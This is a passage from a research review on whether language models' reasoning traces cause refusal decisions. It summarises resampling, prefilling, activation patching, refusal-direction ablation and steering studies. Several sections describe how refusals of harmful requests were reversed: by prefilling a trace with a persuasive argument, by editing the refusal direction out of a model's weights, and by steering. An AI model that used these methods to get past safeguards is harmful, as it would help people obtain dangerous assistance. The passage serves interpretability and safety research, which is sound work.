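The trace does change the decision here, though hardly by weighing considerations. The model randomly samples one of several sentences that mean nearly the same thing, and which one it samples can determine whether it explains how to steal an identity. But one sentence doesn't always fix the outcome. After 12 of the 28 openings, the distilled Llama model refused in some of the 15 continuations and complied in others, with an average score between 0.1 and 0.9. In those cases, the outcome still depended on later text.

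### Cutting the trace after a fifth of its length

Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each request, cut them at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of their length, and sampled eight final answers at each cut. In all four models, continuation variance was below 0.2 at the 20% cut, compared with 0.875 for a coin toss, and fell further at later cuts. They conclude that the model is mostly completing what it has begun, and that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace.

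The average could be below 0.2 even if the answer were still undecided in about a fifth of cases. If 77% of the partial traces always led to the same answer and the other 23% were equally likely to lead to either answer, the average would be 0.23 × 0.875, or about 0.2. The pool also includes both harmful and harmless requests, many of which the model would always treat the same way.

A larger problem is that the model had to answer where the trace stopped, so low variance at 20% means only that it had a firm answer at that point. If it refuses eight times out of eight at the 20% cut and complies eight times out of eight at the end, continuation variance is 0 at both cuts even though the reasoning reversed the decision. Ruling this out requires comparing q at the early cut with q at the end of the same trace.

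Ri and colleagues report how the overall rates change as the cut moves later. In three of the models, compliance with both harmful and harmless requests tended to rise with more reasoning, while in GPT-OSS-20B refusals of both rose. Some answers therefore change along the way, but the rates can't show how many because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Little changed when the researchers blocked the marker that ends the trace, which forced the models to reason past their natural stopping point.

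### Why the two studies can both be right

Yamaguchi and colleagues report that the trace causes the refusal decision, while Ri and colleagues report that it mostly doesn't. Much of the disagreement arises because the two results cover different requests. The sentence-by-sentence experiment used only requests for which some traces end in refusal and others in compliance. Ri and colleagues averaged over everything in their test sets, where such requests may be a small minority. If one request in ten is of this kind, and the model is completely undecided on all of them at the 20% cut, they add less than 0.09 to the average continuation variance. GPT-OSS-20B could therefore reach its decision gradually on every one of these requests and still look settled on average.

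The studies also test different parts of the trace. An opening sentence that determines the outcome falls well within the first fifth of a trace of ordinary length, so the outcome is already settled by the cut. Continuation variance is therefore close to 0, even though the choice of opening changed the answer from a refusal to identity-theft instructions. The middle row of the invented table shows this case. For the distilled model on these requests, it is correct to say both that the trace determines the answer and that the rest of the trace after the opening hardly matters.

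Ri and colleagues describe the trace as largely "post-hoc rationalization", which implies that the decision came before the trace. That isn't true for requests where two traces reliably lead to opposite answers. For the many requests where all traces agree, their evidence is compatible with rationalisation, but also with a model that reaches the same verdict early in every trace.

To test whether reasoning changes the decision, researchers could sample several reasoning traces per request and cut each one at several points. At each cut, they would force an immediate answer and, separately, let the model finish its reasoning several times. Comparing answers across traces shows the influence of the reasoning before the cut, and comparing continuations from the same cut shows whether the decision can still change. If the forced answer differs from the one the model gives after finishing, the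 reasoning in between has reversed the decision.

### When the text changes its mind and the answer doesn't

Reasoning traces often look like deliberation, moving from the danger of a request to an innocent reading and back. Ri and colleagues tested whether these shifts change the answer. They sampled four traces for each of 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests. Three language models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral, and each sentence received the majority label.

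A change of stance is a move from refusal-leaning to compliance-leaning text or the other way round. For each one, the researchers cut the trace at the last sentence of the old stance and again at the last sentence of the new one, then sampled 100 final answers at each cut. The effect of the passage in between is:

effect = s × (refusal rate after − refusal rate before)

Here s is +1 if the text turned towards refusal and −1 if it turned towards compliance. If the text turns towards refusal and the refusal rate rises from 40% to 70%, the effect is +0.3. If the text turns towards compliance and the refusal rate rises by the same amount, the effect is −0.3, because the refusal rate moved in the opposite direction to the text.

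Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one change of stance, depending on the model. Of those changes, 71 to 92% had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three quarters came when the model was already refusing at least 95% of the time or at most 5%. The results were similar for harmful and harmless requests. When a change did have a significant effect, it moved the answer toward the new stance 87 to 98% of the time, so the reasoning does occasionally influence the decision.

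The share of empty changes is probably somewhat too high. With 100 answers at each cut, a refusal rate near 50% has to move by about 14 percentage points before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level, so a real shift from 50% to 60% would usually count as no effect. Labelling errors also raise the share. If the labellers mistake a neutral sentence in the middle of a refusal-leaning trace for a compliance-leaning one, they record two changes of stance that never happened, and neither will affect the answer.

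The labellers did make such errors often enough to matter. All three agreed on 64.4% of sentences, and the labels were least consistent for the models with the most empty changes:

| Model | Agreement between labellers (Fleiss' κ: 0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Changes of stance per trace | Changes without a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.574 | 1.20 | 92% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.581 | 1.43 | 87% |
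| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.662 | 0.66 | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.709 | 0.32 | 72% |

The last column comes from rounded counts per trace. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, and longer, more rambling traces could explain both trends. Even so, the labels are good enough to support the main finding, since nearly three quarters of the changes had no detectable effect even in the model with the most reliable labels. A trace full of "on the other hand" does not necessarily mean that the answer was ever in doubt. Some safety defences reduce the number of these changes further.

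### An agent that settles halfway through

The same model can take much longer to settle on other kinds of decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B a small text maze in which it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model reasoned and then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers cut off the reasoning at about 77 points per decision, forced an immediate choice at each point and recorded the probability of every move.

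Commitment here means the earliest cut in the trace after which the preferred move stays the same until the end. Over 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the trace, and the preferred move changed an average of 6.0 times before commitment. The probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter.

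The model's choice of move in the maze changes much more than its refusals, which mostly look settled after 20% of the reasoning. Some of these changes are only noise among near-equal options. With four moves to choose from, a probability of 0.35 is not far above the 0.25 of a random guess, and a tiny shift can put a different move in front. Refusing or complying is a choice between two options, so it offers fewer ways to switch. But the model also has to trace the route to work out whether to go left, whereas it can often recognise a request for stolen card numbers at once. GPT-OSS-20B can evidently keep a decision open for half of its reasoning, so if its refusals settle earlier, the cause is more likely to be the kind of decision, or the training for it, than a limit built into the model.

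A decision that is committed in this sense can still be changed. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the reasoning claiming that the model's second-choice move was correct. When the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, the added sentence always switched the model's preference to the second choice. Even at 0.95 and above, it did so in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

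### Switching the reasoning off

A cruder test compares answers given with and without reasoning. Ri and colleagues collected 32 answers to each request in each condition, and 70 to 97% of requests kept the same majority label, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. Where labels did change, no model improved on both harmless and harmful requests. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning answer more of both kinds, and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both. The study's more lenient measure gave much the same result, with Phi-4-Reasoning as a mild exception.

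Some of the label changes must be due to chance. If a model refuses a request half the time with or without reasoning, its majority label will differ between two sets of 32 answers about half the time. Counting the label changes between two separate sets of 32 answers, both drawn with reasoning on, would show how many to expect from chance alone.

Earlier experiments had already found that less reasoning can mean fewer harmful answers. *SafeChain* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 models were safer than in their normal mode when a method called ZeroThink disabled their reasoning. They were also safer when forced to reason for longer, so the amount of reasoning can't be the whole explanation. *SafeChain* suggests that a model without a reasoning trace can't reason its way to an unsafe answer, while a model with a longer trace has more chance to reflect. This is a guess, and Ri and colleagues'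 results count against the second half of it, because extra reasoning didn't change much in the four models they tested.

The broadest comparison is *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous manuscript under review for the COLM 2026 conference. It covers 18 models, including five pairs that match a reasoning model with one from the same developer that answers directly. Each model received 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of three runs. Its score, which the manuscript calls calibration, is its refusal rate on harmful requests minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0.

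| Reasoning model / direct model | Reasoning | Direct | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | 0.71 | 0.54 | +0.17 (0.10 to 0.25) |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.74 | 0.72 | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.65 | −0.13 (−0.20 to −0.06) |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | 0.43 | 0.65 | −0.22 (−0.30 to −0.14) |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | −0.36 (−0.43 to −0.30) |

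Only DeepSeek R1 was clearly better than its partner. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of the harmful requests, which would make it look very safe on ASR alone, but it also refused 49% of the harmless ones.

Most of these pairs can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in age, size or training, as GPT-4.1 Mini and o4-mini do. The manuscript calls the Qwen3 pair its best-controlled comparison, since both versions share a base model. In that pair, the direct version did better than the reasoning version by 6.7 percentage points on harmful requests and 15.3 on harmless ones. This is a worse result for reasoning than any in Ri and colleagues' on-and-off comparison, where each model's gains on one kind of request offset its losses on the other.

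The manuscript also sorts 2,844 traces by type. When a trace treated the decision as difficult and argued both sides, the model was right on 81% of harmful and 81% of harmless requests. When a trace assessed the request but treated the decision as obvious, the figures were 61% and 97%. The manuscript calls the second pattern a "red flag", which is right for harmful requests. But the averages are 81% and 79%, so the two patterns differ mainly in which requests the model gets wrong, and hardly at all in overall accuracy. A model may also argue both sides mainly on harder requests, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of how arguing both sides affects the decision.

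In the manuscript's direct test of switching reasoning off, a system prompt told seven reasoning models to answer without step-by-step reasoning, but five reasoned anyway. Calibration fell by 0.23 in o4-mini and by 0.02 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two models that followed the instruction. The manuscript's interpretation is that o4-mini depends on its reasoning. However, calibration also fell by between 0.17 and 0.31 in four of the five models that kept reasoning. The instruction evidently lowers calibration by itself, perhaps by acting as pressure to comply, and o4-mini's drop is about what the instruction would have caused without any loss of reasoning. Disabling the reasoning trace through the model's settings or chat format avoids this confound because the wording of the request stays the same.

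## Testing whether opposing reasoning can reverse the decision

When all of a model's traces lead to the same answer, resampling can't show whether different reasoning would have changed it, because the model never wrote any. Researchers can instead write an argument against the model's usual decision, prefill the trace with it, let the model continue, and check whether the final answer changes.

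The test should include both harmless requests that the model normally answers, paired with reasoning that they are dangerous, and harmful requests that it normally refuses, paired with reasoning that they are acceptable. If the test covered only harmless requests, it couldn't distinguish a model that responds to the argument from one that refuses whenever its reasoning trace starts oddly. The second kind of model would not start complying with harmful requests, so reversals in both directions are much better evidence that the content of the reasoning matters.

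### How to run the two-way test

1. Sample perhaps 32 answers to each request with nothing supplied. Keep the harmless requests that the model nearly always answers and the harmful ones that it nearly always refuses.
2. For each request, write opposing reasoning at several strengths, from a mild remark to a full argument.
3. Write a neutral passage of the same length, for instance one that only restates the request.
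4. Prefill the trace with each text, let the model finish reasoning and answer, and sample again.
5. Label the final answers and count a reversal when the majority label changes. Compare the count with the number of reversals after the neutral passage.
6. Report the two directions separately, with confidence intervals.

If the supplied text ends with the conclusion that the model should refuse, a refusal may only show that the model continued the text consistently. A version that gives the reasons but not the conclusion leaves the model to reach its own.

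Combined with a first-token probe, the test can distinguish an early commitment from a reversible one:

| | Opposing reasoning changes the answer | Opposing reasoning doesn't change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe predicts the answer before the trace** | Reversible commitment | Early commitment, at least against the arguments tried |
| **Probe can't predict the answer** | The decision probably forms in the trace | The probe probably missed an early decision |

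Whether a refusal holds can depend partly on the strength of the opposing reasoning. A model that still refuses after a mild remark may comply after a full argument, so researchers who claim that a model commits to its decision early should report which arguments failed to change it.

### Reversals in both directions in GPT-OSS-20B

The main study of this kind, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026), applied the two-way test to GPT-OSS-20B.

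Opposing reasoning made the model refuse all 7 harmless requests. At the strongest level of argument, the model also complied with 6 of the 10 harmful requests it had reliably refused before. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test on the same 10 requests, the model complied with 5.

With so few requests, the true rates could be very different from the observed ones. The Wilson interval gives a range for a proportion p observed in n cases:

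(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 reversals out of 10, the 95% Wilson interval (z = 1.96) runs from about 0.31 to 0.83, with its center at 0.57. For 7 out of 7, it runs from 7/(7 + 3.84), or 0.65, to 1.00. The simpler formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) would give 7 out of 7 an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that seven requests are enough to prove the model always reverses its decision. For the 5 out of 10 in the repeat, the Wilson interval is 0.24 to 0.76. Pooling the two runs into 11 out of 20 would overstate the precision, because the second run used no new requests. Narrowing the interval around 60% to about ten percentage points either way would take roughly 90 different requests.

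These results show that reasoning can reverse the decision in both directions, but not that the model is easier to argue into refusing than out of it. If reversal were equally likely in both directions, all four failures would fall among the ten harmful requests about 9% of the time by chance. The starting points also differed. The model began at the ceiling on the harmful requests, refusing every one, while Reblitz-Richardson describes the harmless ones as "unsaturated", so the model may already have been closer to changing its answer on those. A companion paper, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), warns that a comparison between directions is confounded when one starts at a ceiling.

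The study varied the strength of the argument to control for the possibility that the model just accepted a claim that the request was harmless. Reversals became more common as the argument got stronger, which a bare claim wouldn't explain. But a stronger argument may also state its conclusion more firmly, and the paper's illustrative arguments for both directions end by saying what the model should do, so the results can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the stated conclusion. A neutral passage, like the sentence Okcu and colleagues used in their maze, would also have shown how many reversals prefilled text causes regardless of its content.

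Even so, GPT-OSS-20B's decisions fit the idea of a reversible commitment. Ri and colleagues could predict most of its refusals before the trace began, and Reblitz-Richardson changed at least some of its decisions by supplying the right argument at the start of the trace. This is compatible with the finding that the model's answer is usually settled a fifth of the way through, because the argument came before that point. Inserting the same argument halfway through would test whether a settled refusal can still be reversed.

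### A control that removed half the evidence

Reblitz-Richardson also looked for the reversal in the model's activations. The refusal direction is the average activation on requests the model refuses minus the average on requests it answers. Projecting activations onto this direction gives a number for how far they are towards refusal. As the argument for a harmful request got stronger, the number measured at the end of the supplied text moved towards compliance in all ten cases. The number measured at the start of the final answer also did so in all eight cases that reached one.

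This movement along the refusal direction is weak evidence that the argument acts on the model's representation of refusal. Reblitz-Richardson measured the same movement along 500 random directions, matched to the way the model's activations normally vary. The activations moved further along about one in five of these than along the refusal direction (p between 0.17 and 0.23). New text changes the activations in many ways at once, so movement along any one direction is unremarkable, and the paper bases its claim of reversibility only on the model's answers. Anyone who reports that a probe's reading shifted after a prefill needs the same control.

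Two of the ten harmful requests in that measurement never reached a final answer, so the reversal rate depends on whether unfinished runs are counted. Five reversals would be 50% of ten requests but 63% of eight. Testers should decide how to count unfinished runs before they see the results.

### Copying activations between matched requests

The study compares GPT-OSS-20B with three models that answer without a reasoning trace: Ai2's OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. These models have no reasoning to prefill, so Reblitz-Richardson changed their activations directly through interchange patching.

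Interchange patching starts with two matched requests that share most of their wording but differ in whether they are harmful. One might ask for help embezzling an employer's money and the other for help keeping honest accounts of it. The researcher runs the model on both, then copies activations from one run into the other at a chosen layer and lets the model carry on. If the copied activations come from the harmful request, the patch adds harmful content to a harmless request. Copying the other way removes harmful content. The effect is the change in a measure of refusal:

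effect = refusal measure with the patch − refusal measure without it

Like the projection above, this measure reflects the model's internal leaning rather than its refusal rate. An effect of 0.142 therefore doesn't mean 14 more refusals per hundred requests, and Qwen2.5-7B's effects go as low as −2.70, which is impossible for a rate.

For Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson used 36 pairs of requests near the level of severity at which the model refuses about half the time, so that its tendency to refuse could rise or fall. Adding harmful content at layer 16 of 32 changed the measure by +0.142 (95% interval 0.086 to 0.212), with the expected sign in 81% of cases. Removing it changed the measure by −0.014 (95% interval −0.084 to 0.052), with the expected sign in 51% of cases, about as often as chance.

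One number summarises the imbalance:

A = (|adding| − |removing|) / (|adding| + |removing|)

For Llama this is (0.142 − 0.014) / (0.142 + 0.014) = +0.82. A value of 0 would mean that both patches had equally large effects, and a negative value would mean that removing harmful content had a larger effect than adding it. Qwen2.5-7B responded in both directions (+0.68 for adding harmful content and −2.70 for removing it), which gives −0.60. OLMo-3 also responded in both directions, with a change of −0.62 when the patch removed harmful content.

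Patching Llama at other layers produced a different result. Removing harmful content changed its refusal measure by −0.12 at layer 8, −0.11 at layer 12 and −0.20 at layer 14, and the effect disappeared only at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama commits early, meaning that the decision forms before layer 16 while the model processes the prompt. All three models form a leaning before they write anything, and the patches show how late in that processing a change to the input can still affect it.

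The companion paper warns that the choice of layer can mislead anyone comparing models. A patch that has no effect at one layer may have been applied too late. At layer 16, Llama seemed unusual because its refusal could be switched on but not off. At layer 12, A was −0.28 in Llama and −0.54 in OLMo, and Llama's interval included 0, so the two models are no longer clearly different.

The patch may also have covered too few tokens. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) took seven statements that a model refused and patched in activations from the same content phrased as a question. Patching only the punctuation mark removed none of the refusals. Patching the final token of the prompt removed four or five, depending on the layer, and patching all 22 tokens from the punctuation mark to the end of the prompt removed all seven. If Llama has copied the signs of harm to several tokens by layer 16, patching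 some of them would leave enough elsewhere to sustain the refusal, while adding harm at the same tokens could still trigger one. That would produce the same imbalance even if the decision were reversible. Llama's leaning still responded to added harm at layer 16, so it can't have been completely fixed.

### What the refusal depends on in each model

Reblitz-Richardson also asked which features of a request, as represented in the model's activations, influence a refusal. The refusal might depend on a narrow signal that the request is harmful, or on much more of what the model represents about right and wrong.

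To separate these possibilities, the study first finds up to 16 directions that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text. It then copies only the part of the activations that lies along the first k of them. The result, called the transfer, is:

R(k) = effect of copying k directions / effect of copying everything

In the first 23 pairs for OLMo-3, copying everything changed the refusal measure by −0.0833. Copying only a single direction associated with harm changed it by −0.0261, so the transfer was 0.31. A random set of three directions had almost no effect, at −0.0005. With 19 more pairs added, the transfer for growing numbers of moral directions was:

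| Moral directions copied | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Moral judgement here means the model's internal leaning towards approval or disapproval. Adding more moral directions to the patch keeps increasing its effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal stops growing after three. The single harm direction transfers 0.33 on its own, so the other moral directions seem to add nothing to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusal uses the model's perception of harm but not most of its moral knowledge.

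The data support that interpretation only weakly. A related comparison of how much moral content transfers to refusal and to judgement gave a difference of 0.21, but its interval ran from −0.07 to 0.39. The paper used 42 pairs and estimates that settling the question would take about 140. "Reads harm" also describes only part of what happens, because the harm direction accounts for a third of the full effect, and about three quarters of the effect comes from outside the 16 moral directions. The other influences on OLMo's refusals are mostly unidentified.

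Across the four models, the results are:

| Model | What refusal depends on | How the decision responds | Reblitz-Richardson's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Harm: transfer levels off at 0.24, against 0.66 for judgement | Removing harm by patching: −0.62 | Commits at or after layer 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More than the harm direction (0.54 against 0.38), but how much more is unresolved | Patching: +0.68 and −2.70 | Responds in both directions |
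| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad moral content: 0.85, against 0.79 for judgement | Patching at layer 16: +0.142 and −0.014 | Commits early |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Harm, from correlation only | Prefilled reasoning: 7 of 7 and 6 of 10 | Reversible |

The evidence differs between rows. For GPT-OSS-20B, the study measured the similarity between directions inside the trace (0.49 between refusal and harm, 0.13 between refusal and the remaining moral content), but didn't use patching to test what refusal depends on. The patching figures are changes in an internal measure, while the GPT-OSS figures count changed answers. OLMo-3's behaviour is also hard to compare, because it refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a series of increasingly harmful intent.

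The clean division between a narrow reader and a broad one also depends partly on which layer is measured. Llama's figures come from layer 12, where OLMo's transfer was 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement. That gap of 0.10 is much smaller than the one in OLMo's row, and smaller than the 0.12 gap that the paper calls unresolved in Qwen. Even at the matched layer, though, moral content transfers about twice as much of Llama's refusal as of OLMo's.

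### The hypothesis that narrower refusals are easier to reverse

Reblitz-Richardson hypothesizes from this table that a refusal is easier to reverse the fewer features it depends on. In OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B, refusal seems to depend on roughly one direction, and the decision comes late or is reversible. In Llama it depends on roughly eight, and the decision comes early. One possible explanation is that if a refusal depends on a single signal of harm, an argument that weakens that signal may be enough to remove the refusal. If it also depends on signals of dishonesty, cruelty and unfairness, an argument that addresses only the harm leaves the others in place.

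The data can't confirm this, as the paper says. Only three models have clear results for both the breadth of the refusal and the timing of the decision. They also differ in developer, size, tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and whether they were trained to reason, and any of these differences could explain the pattern. Llama is the only one of the three with a broad refusal and the only one with an early decision, but two labels assigned at random would fall on the same model a third of the time. Qwen adds little evidence because its refusal is between narrow and broad, although its response to patching resembles OLMo's.

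More importantly, "reversible" doesn't mean the same thing in each row. Reblitz-Richardson used written arguments on GPT-OSS-20B but changed Llama's activations directly. No result in the table shows that a written argument would fail on Llama, or that patching a late layer would affect GPT-OSS-20B. The difference in results could come from the tests as easily as from the models.

Removing the refusal direction altogether gives the hypothesis mixed support. Editing it out of the weights reduced refusals of harmful requests from 57.5% to 0% in OLMo and from 100% to 0% in Qwen, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama. Llama also got worse at moral judgement, falling from 36 correct answers out of 48 to 29, which fits the claim that its refusal shares features with its wider moral knowledge. GPT-OSS-20B is an exception, because its refusal looks narrow but no single-direction edit removed it. The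 best attempt that left the text coherent reversed 4% of refusals. Evidently, argument can reverse a refusal that resists this kind of editing, so the two vulnerabilities need separate tests.

The effect of removing the refusal direction also depends on the method. When Reblitz-Richardson subtracted OLMo's refusal direction from the activations at one layer, without editing the weights, the model switched from refusal to compliance on 17 of 100 harmful requests and from compliance to refusal on 33, so the refusal rate rose from 62% to 78%.

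A better test of the hypothesis would change one thing at a time. The paper suggests comparing versions of the same base model with and without training to reason, or models of different sizes from one family. The first comparison is already possible with OLMo-3, which has both an Instruct and a Think version. It is also possible with Llama, because DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from Llama-3.1-8B. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the opening sentence of the distilled model's reasoning trace could determine whether it refused. If the original Llama does commit early, training on reasoning traces seems to have undone that early commitment, at least on the requests they selected.

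### What the author makes of it, and what others have found

Reblitz-Richardson sees a possible advantage in reversible refusals. A decision that depends on written reasoning is easier to audit than one the model makes before it writes, because a reader can see the argument that changed it. But an attacker can also write that argument, so the implications for safety training depend on who can control the start of the reasoning trace.

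The paper also offers an explanation for why refusals are so easy to remove. In OLMo-3, for which Ai2 has published intermediate versions, the moral directions formed during pretraining, when the model learned from general text. By the end of that stage, they had a similarity of 0.999 to their final pretrained form. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest forerunner in the pretrained model. Later training seems to have added refusal as a small, mostly separate mechanism. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that safety training might make refusals deeper by connecting them to more of the model's moral knowledge, but hasn't tested this.

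No reply or independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Reblitz-Richardson published the main decision rules before computing the results and has released the underlying data. But all of the work comes from one research programme with one author, and the companion paper lists replication by others as future work.

The nearest independent test comes from *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (ICML 2026), which combined prefilled reasoning with activation steering in the larger GPT-OSS-120B. With prefilled reasoning alone, the model still refused some harmful requests. This agrees with the result in the smaller model, where four or five in ten refusals held. The paper proposes that refusal depends on an early signal of harm as well as on the written reasoning, and that another mechanism affects how far the reasoning can override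 that signal. Yang and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that the model's own reasoning may also strengthen a refusal.

### Recovering from altered reasoning on ordinary tasks

If a model followed any text in its trace, a reversed refusal would reveal little about refusal itself. Experiments on mathematics, science and logic show that most reasoning models do not follow inserted text so readily. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine had solved. The researchers cut each model's own correct trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and altered it. Some alterations were harmless, such as a paraphrase. Others inserted random characters, an unrelated encyclopaedia paragraph, a false mathematical fact or a wrong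 step. The model then continued from the altered trace eight times, and counted as robust on that problem if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

Most models recovered from nearly everything, though less well when the alteration came early. On the logic problems, the researchers also inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them:

| Model | Correct after one wrong step | Correct after five |
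|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |

The distilled Llama model can usually correct five planted errors in a logic problem, but its refusals can depend on the wording of one opening sentence.

Part of the reason may be that the model can check the steps in a logic problem. It can recalculate an inserted step that claims 7 × 8 is 54, but if inserted reasoning claims that a user has a legitimate purpose, the request may contain nothing that lets the model verify it. The interventions also differ, since a wrong step is one error in otherwise correct reasoning, while the two-way test supplies an argument for the opposite conclusion from the start. Ordinary answers can also be easy to change, as Cox and colleagues found when they replaced whole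 reasoning traces with misleading arguments.

Models also recovered less well in other studies where less of the reasoning in the trace was their own. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that models could usually identify an unhelpful thought when asked to, but struggled to recover when the same thought appeared in their trace. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones after short irrelevant thoughts. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models altered reference solutions to mathematical problems, and arithmetic errors reduced the small models' accuracy by 50 to 60%. Von Recum and colleagues instead altered traces that the same model had written.

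Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover from altered reasoning. In the traces that von Recum and colleagues studied, about 15% of sentences normally expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. That share rose sharply after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. When an unrelated passage was inserted 10% of the way through the trace, adding "Wait" after it raised the share of logic problems on which models were robust by 20.5 percentage points on average. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised it by only 0.9 points, perhaps because the models already detected most of those errors.

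Paraphrasing had the opposite effect, cutting the share of doubting sentences to about 7%. It also shortened most models' traces and caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though it was meant to preserve the content. A judge model found that 2 to 8% of the paraphrases had changed the reasoning, which could account for some of the loss, but the models also continued in the paraphrases' more confident style.

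This matters for the two-way test because a tester's argument will usually be more fluent and confident than the model's own reasoning. A reversal may occur partly because that style discourages the model from questioning what it has just read. Writing the same argument in two styles, one confident and one with the model's typical hesitations, would show how much the style contributes. The test also needs a generous token limit. Inserting an unrelated paragraph more than tripled the length of the remaining reasoning on average, and a model that runs out of tokens while recovering gives no answer to label.

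## Separating the written reasoning from the model's internal state

When an argument in the trace turns a refusal into compliance, as in the two-way test on GPT-OSS-20B, both the text and the model's activations change. An unmodified model computes its activations from the text, so the same request and trace give the same activations. To measure what the text and the activations each contribute, researchers have to change the activations while keeping the text the same, or keep a changed text after they stop interfering with the activations.

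A request can affect the model's answer indirectly, through the reasoning trace the model writes about it, and directly, because the request is still in context when the model answers. Steering that weakens a refusal might therefore make the trace more compliant, change how the model answers after a given trace, or do both.

A crossed design separates these effects. Let C(s, t) be the compliance rate when steering s is on (1) or off (0) during the answer, and t is either the model's original trace or one that it wrote under steering:

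direct effect = C(1, original) − C(0, original)

effect through the trace = C(0, rewritten) − C(0, original)

total effect = C(1, rewritten) − C(0, original)

If changing both the activations and the trace reverses more refusals than the sum of those reversed by changing each alone, some refusals are reversed only when both change.

### The refusal direction in chat models

Most steering experiments on refusal use the refusal direction, r, from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). This vector is a model's average activations on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. The paper calculated it for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

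Besides steering with r, which adds αr to the activations h, researchers can ablate it, which removes whatever part of h lies along r:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r rescaled to length 1. Suppose the activations were two numbers, (3, 4), and r̂ were (1, 0). Ablation would give (0, 4) whatever the first number had been. Steering with αr = (−5, 0) would give (−2, 4), so it can push the activations well past zero along r̂.

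In the 13 chat models, ablating the direction r stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Benchmark results hardly changed. Arditi and colleagues caution that it is unclear what r represents. Harmful and harmless requests differ in more than whether the model refuses them, so r may also include the model's recognition of harm. *HARC* (2026) measured separate directions for harm and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. They were close together in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones, and the pattern recurred in five model families. Steering at a middle layer could therefore weaken the model's recognition of harm as well as make refusal less likely.

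### Steering with the trace kept, removed or rewritten

Yang and colleagues applied most of the crossed design to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They calculated the refusal direction from 100 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones that the model refused, then tested it on 100 other harmful requests, all of which the model refused without steering. They steered at one layer, across every token, and used a guard model to label the answers.

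| Steering | Trace | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Direction measured at the end of the request | Original | 39% |
| Direction measured at the end of the trace | Original | 43% |
| Direction measured at the end of the request | None | 70% |
| Direction measured at the end of the request | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

The effect of steering varied by layer, and the 39% and 43% are the highest rates at any layer.

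For the direction from the end of the request, the direct effect is 39 points, the effect through the trace is 48 and the total is 94. The rewritten trace alone produces about half of the full reversal (48/94, or 51%). According to the paper's abstract, the trace retains "48% of this effect", but 48% is the compliance rate, not the share of the total effect.

The separate effects sum to 87, so at least 7 of the 100 refusals were reversed only when steering was combined with a rewritten trace. The true number is probably higher. If the 39 and the 48 overlapped only by chance, about 32 refusals would have persisted under either change alone, and the combination would have reversed at least 26 of those. We would expect this if refusal had two partly independent causes, one in the written trace and one in the model's processing of the request.

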